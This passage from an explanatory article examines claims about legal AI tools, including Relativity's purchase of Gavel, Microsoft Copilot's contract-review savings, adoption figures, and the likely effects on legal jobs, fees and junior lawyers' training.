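Relativity, best known for software that searches documents for lawsuits, bought a smaller company, Gavel, on 12 June. Gavel makes tools for drafting and reviewing legal documents in Word, and Relativity plans to let lawyers edit and redline there while each change syncs back to the case file. Relativity, a Microsoft partner, now owns a Word tool that competes with Microsoft's. LawFuel's *Relativity’s Legal AI Play Takes Aim at Microsoft Word* (2026) treats the purchase as part of a wider move from finding information to producing finished documents. The purchase came six weeks after the Legal Agent preview, but Relativity may well have been planning it for longer.

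### What the customer accounts are worth

Aneesh Mehta, a senior corporate counsel at Microsoft, said that a review that might take an hour can often take several minutes with Copilot. This is one employee's estimate, published in Microsoft's launch announcement without details of the type of contract or how many reviews Mehta had timed.

The ten-minute figure may also cover only part of the job. Mehta described using Copilot for "the first pass", and reading its edits and the rest of the contract takes more time. Cutting an hour to ten minutes would save 83%, but Uber reported an average saving of just over 20% for its own redlining tool. Both figures could be accurate if Mehta was describing the first pass on a simple contract and Uber was measuring full reviews of all kinds.

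Matt Simpkin, chief information officer of the law firm Clyde & Co, said that adoption of Copilot was approaching 90% and that the firm would give every colleague a premium licence. The firm presumably expects that spending to be worthwhile. However, it had been introducing Copilot for a year, mostly before the legal skills were generally available, so lawyers may have been using it for emails and meeting notes. The announcement gives no figure for time saved on contracts. Gunilla Schütz-Wicher, a senior lawyer at the energy company Uniper, had tested the Legal Agent and said only that she saw its potential.

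Microsoft (2024) made a similar claim in an earlier customer story about Clifford Chance, writing that routine tasks that once took hours now took minutes. The firm couldn't bill clients for those tasks, so the story is weak evidence about contract review.

Other figures measure use. A report by FTI Consulting and Relativity found that 87% of companies' top lawyers said their teams used generative AI in 2026, up from 44% a year earlier and 20% in 2023. A team counts as a user even if only one member tried a chatbot once. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026) cites these numbers to encourage more companies to adopt the technology. Junestrand says Legora's daily users spend more than two hours a day on its platform. That figure doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without it.

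### Jobs and fees

Junestrand, Legora's chief executive, predicts that there will be more legal work than lawyers to do it. Halimah DeLaine Prado, Google's general counsel, told Axios that AI was "a complement, not a replacement" (*Google's general counsel says AI can't replace human judgment*, 2026). These forecasts may be right, but both companies sell AI to lawyers, who are unlikely to buy a product advertised as their replacement.

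Whether time savings lead to job cuts depends on how much more work there is to do. In the earlier invented example, a careful review with Copilot takes 140 minutes instead of 180. A lawyer who reviews ten such contracts a week would save nearly seven hours, and a team of six would save 40. The employer could manage with five lawyers, or keep all six and review 17 more contracts a week. Many companies sign routine contracts that no lawyer has read, so the extra work may well exist. But if the saving were as large as Mehta's estimate suggests, the team would need several times as many contracts to stay busy.

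Who benefits from the saved time depends on how the firm charges. Suppose the retailer sends its contracts to an outside firm that charges $400 an hour. A three-hour review costs $1,200. Using Copilot and fully checking its work would save 40 minutes, and American ethics guidance doesn't let the firm bill for time it saved, so the review would cost about $933. The firm would lose $267 unless it filled the 40 minutes with other paid work. Under a flat fee of $1,200, the firm would keep the benefit until the retailer asked for a lower price.

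The retailer could also stop sending routine reviews to law firms and give its own lawyers Copilot. One avoided review would pay for more than three years of a licence, although the in-house lawyers would still have to find time to do the reviews. Legal departments are buying their own tools. They made up more than 40% of Legora's new customers in the third quarter, according to 孙. That share doesn't measure how much work they have taken back from law firms, and some may be using the tools on contracts they always handled themselves.

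Junior lawyers have the most to lose from a faster first pass, because many of them do that work and learn from it. Someone who has read a hundred liability clauses is more likely to notice that "the twelve months before the claim" gives little protection in the first month of a contract. If Copilot does the first pass, a junior lawyer has to check its findings with less of that experience. A firm can reduce the problem by having juniors review some contracts themselves before they open Copilot's results, but it gives up part of the time saved.
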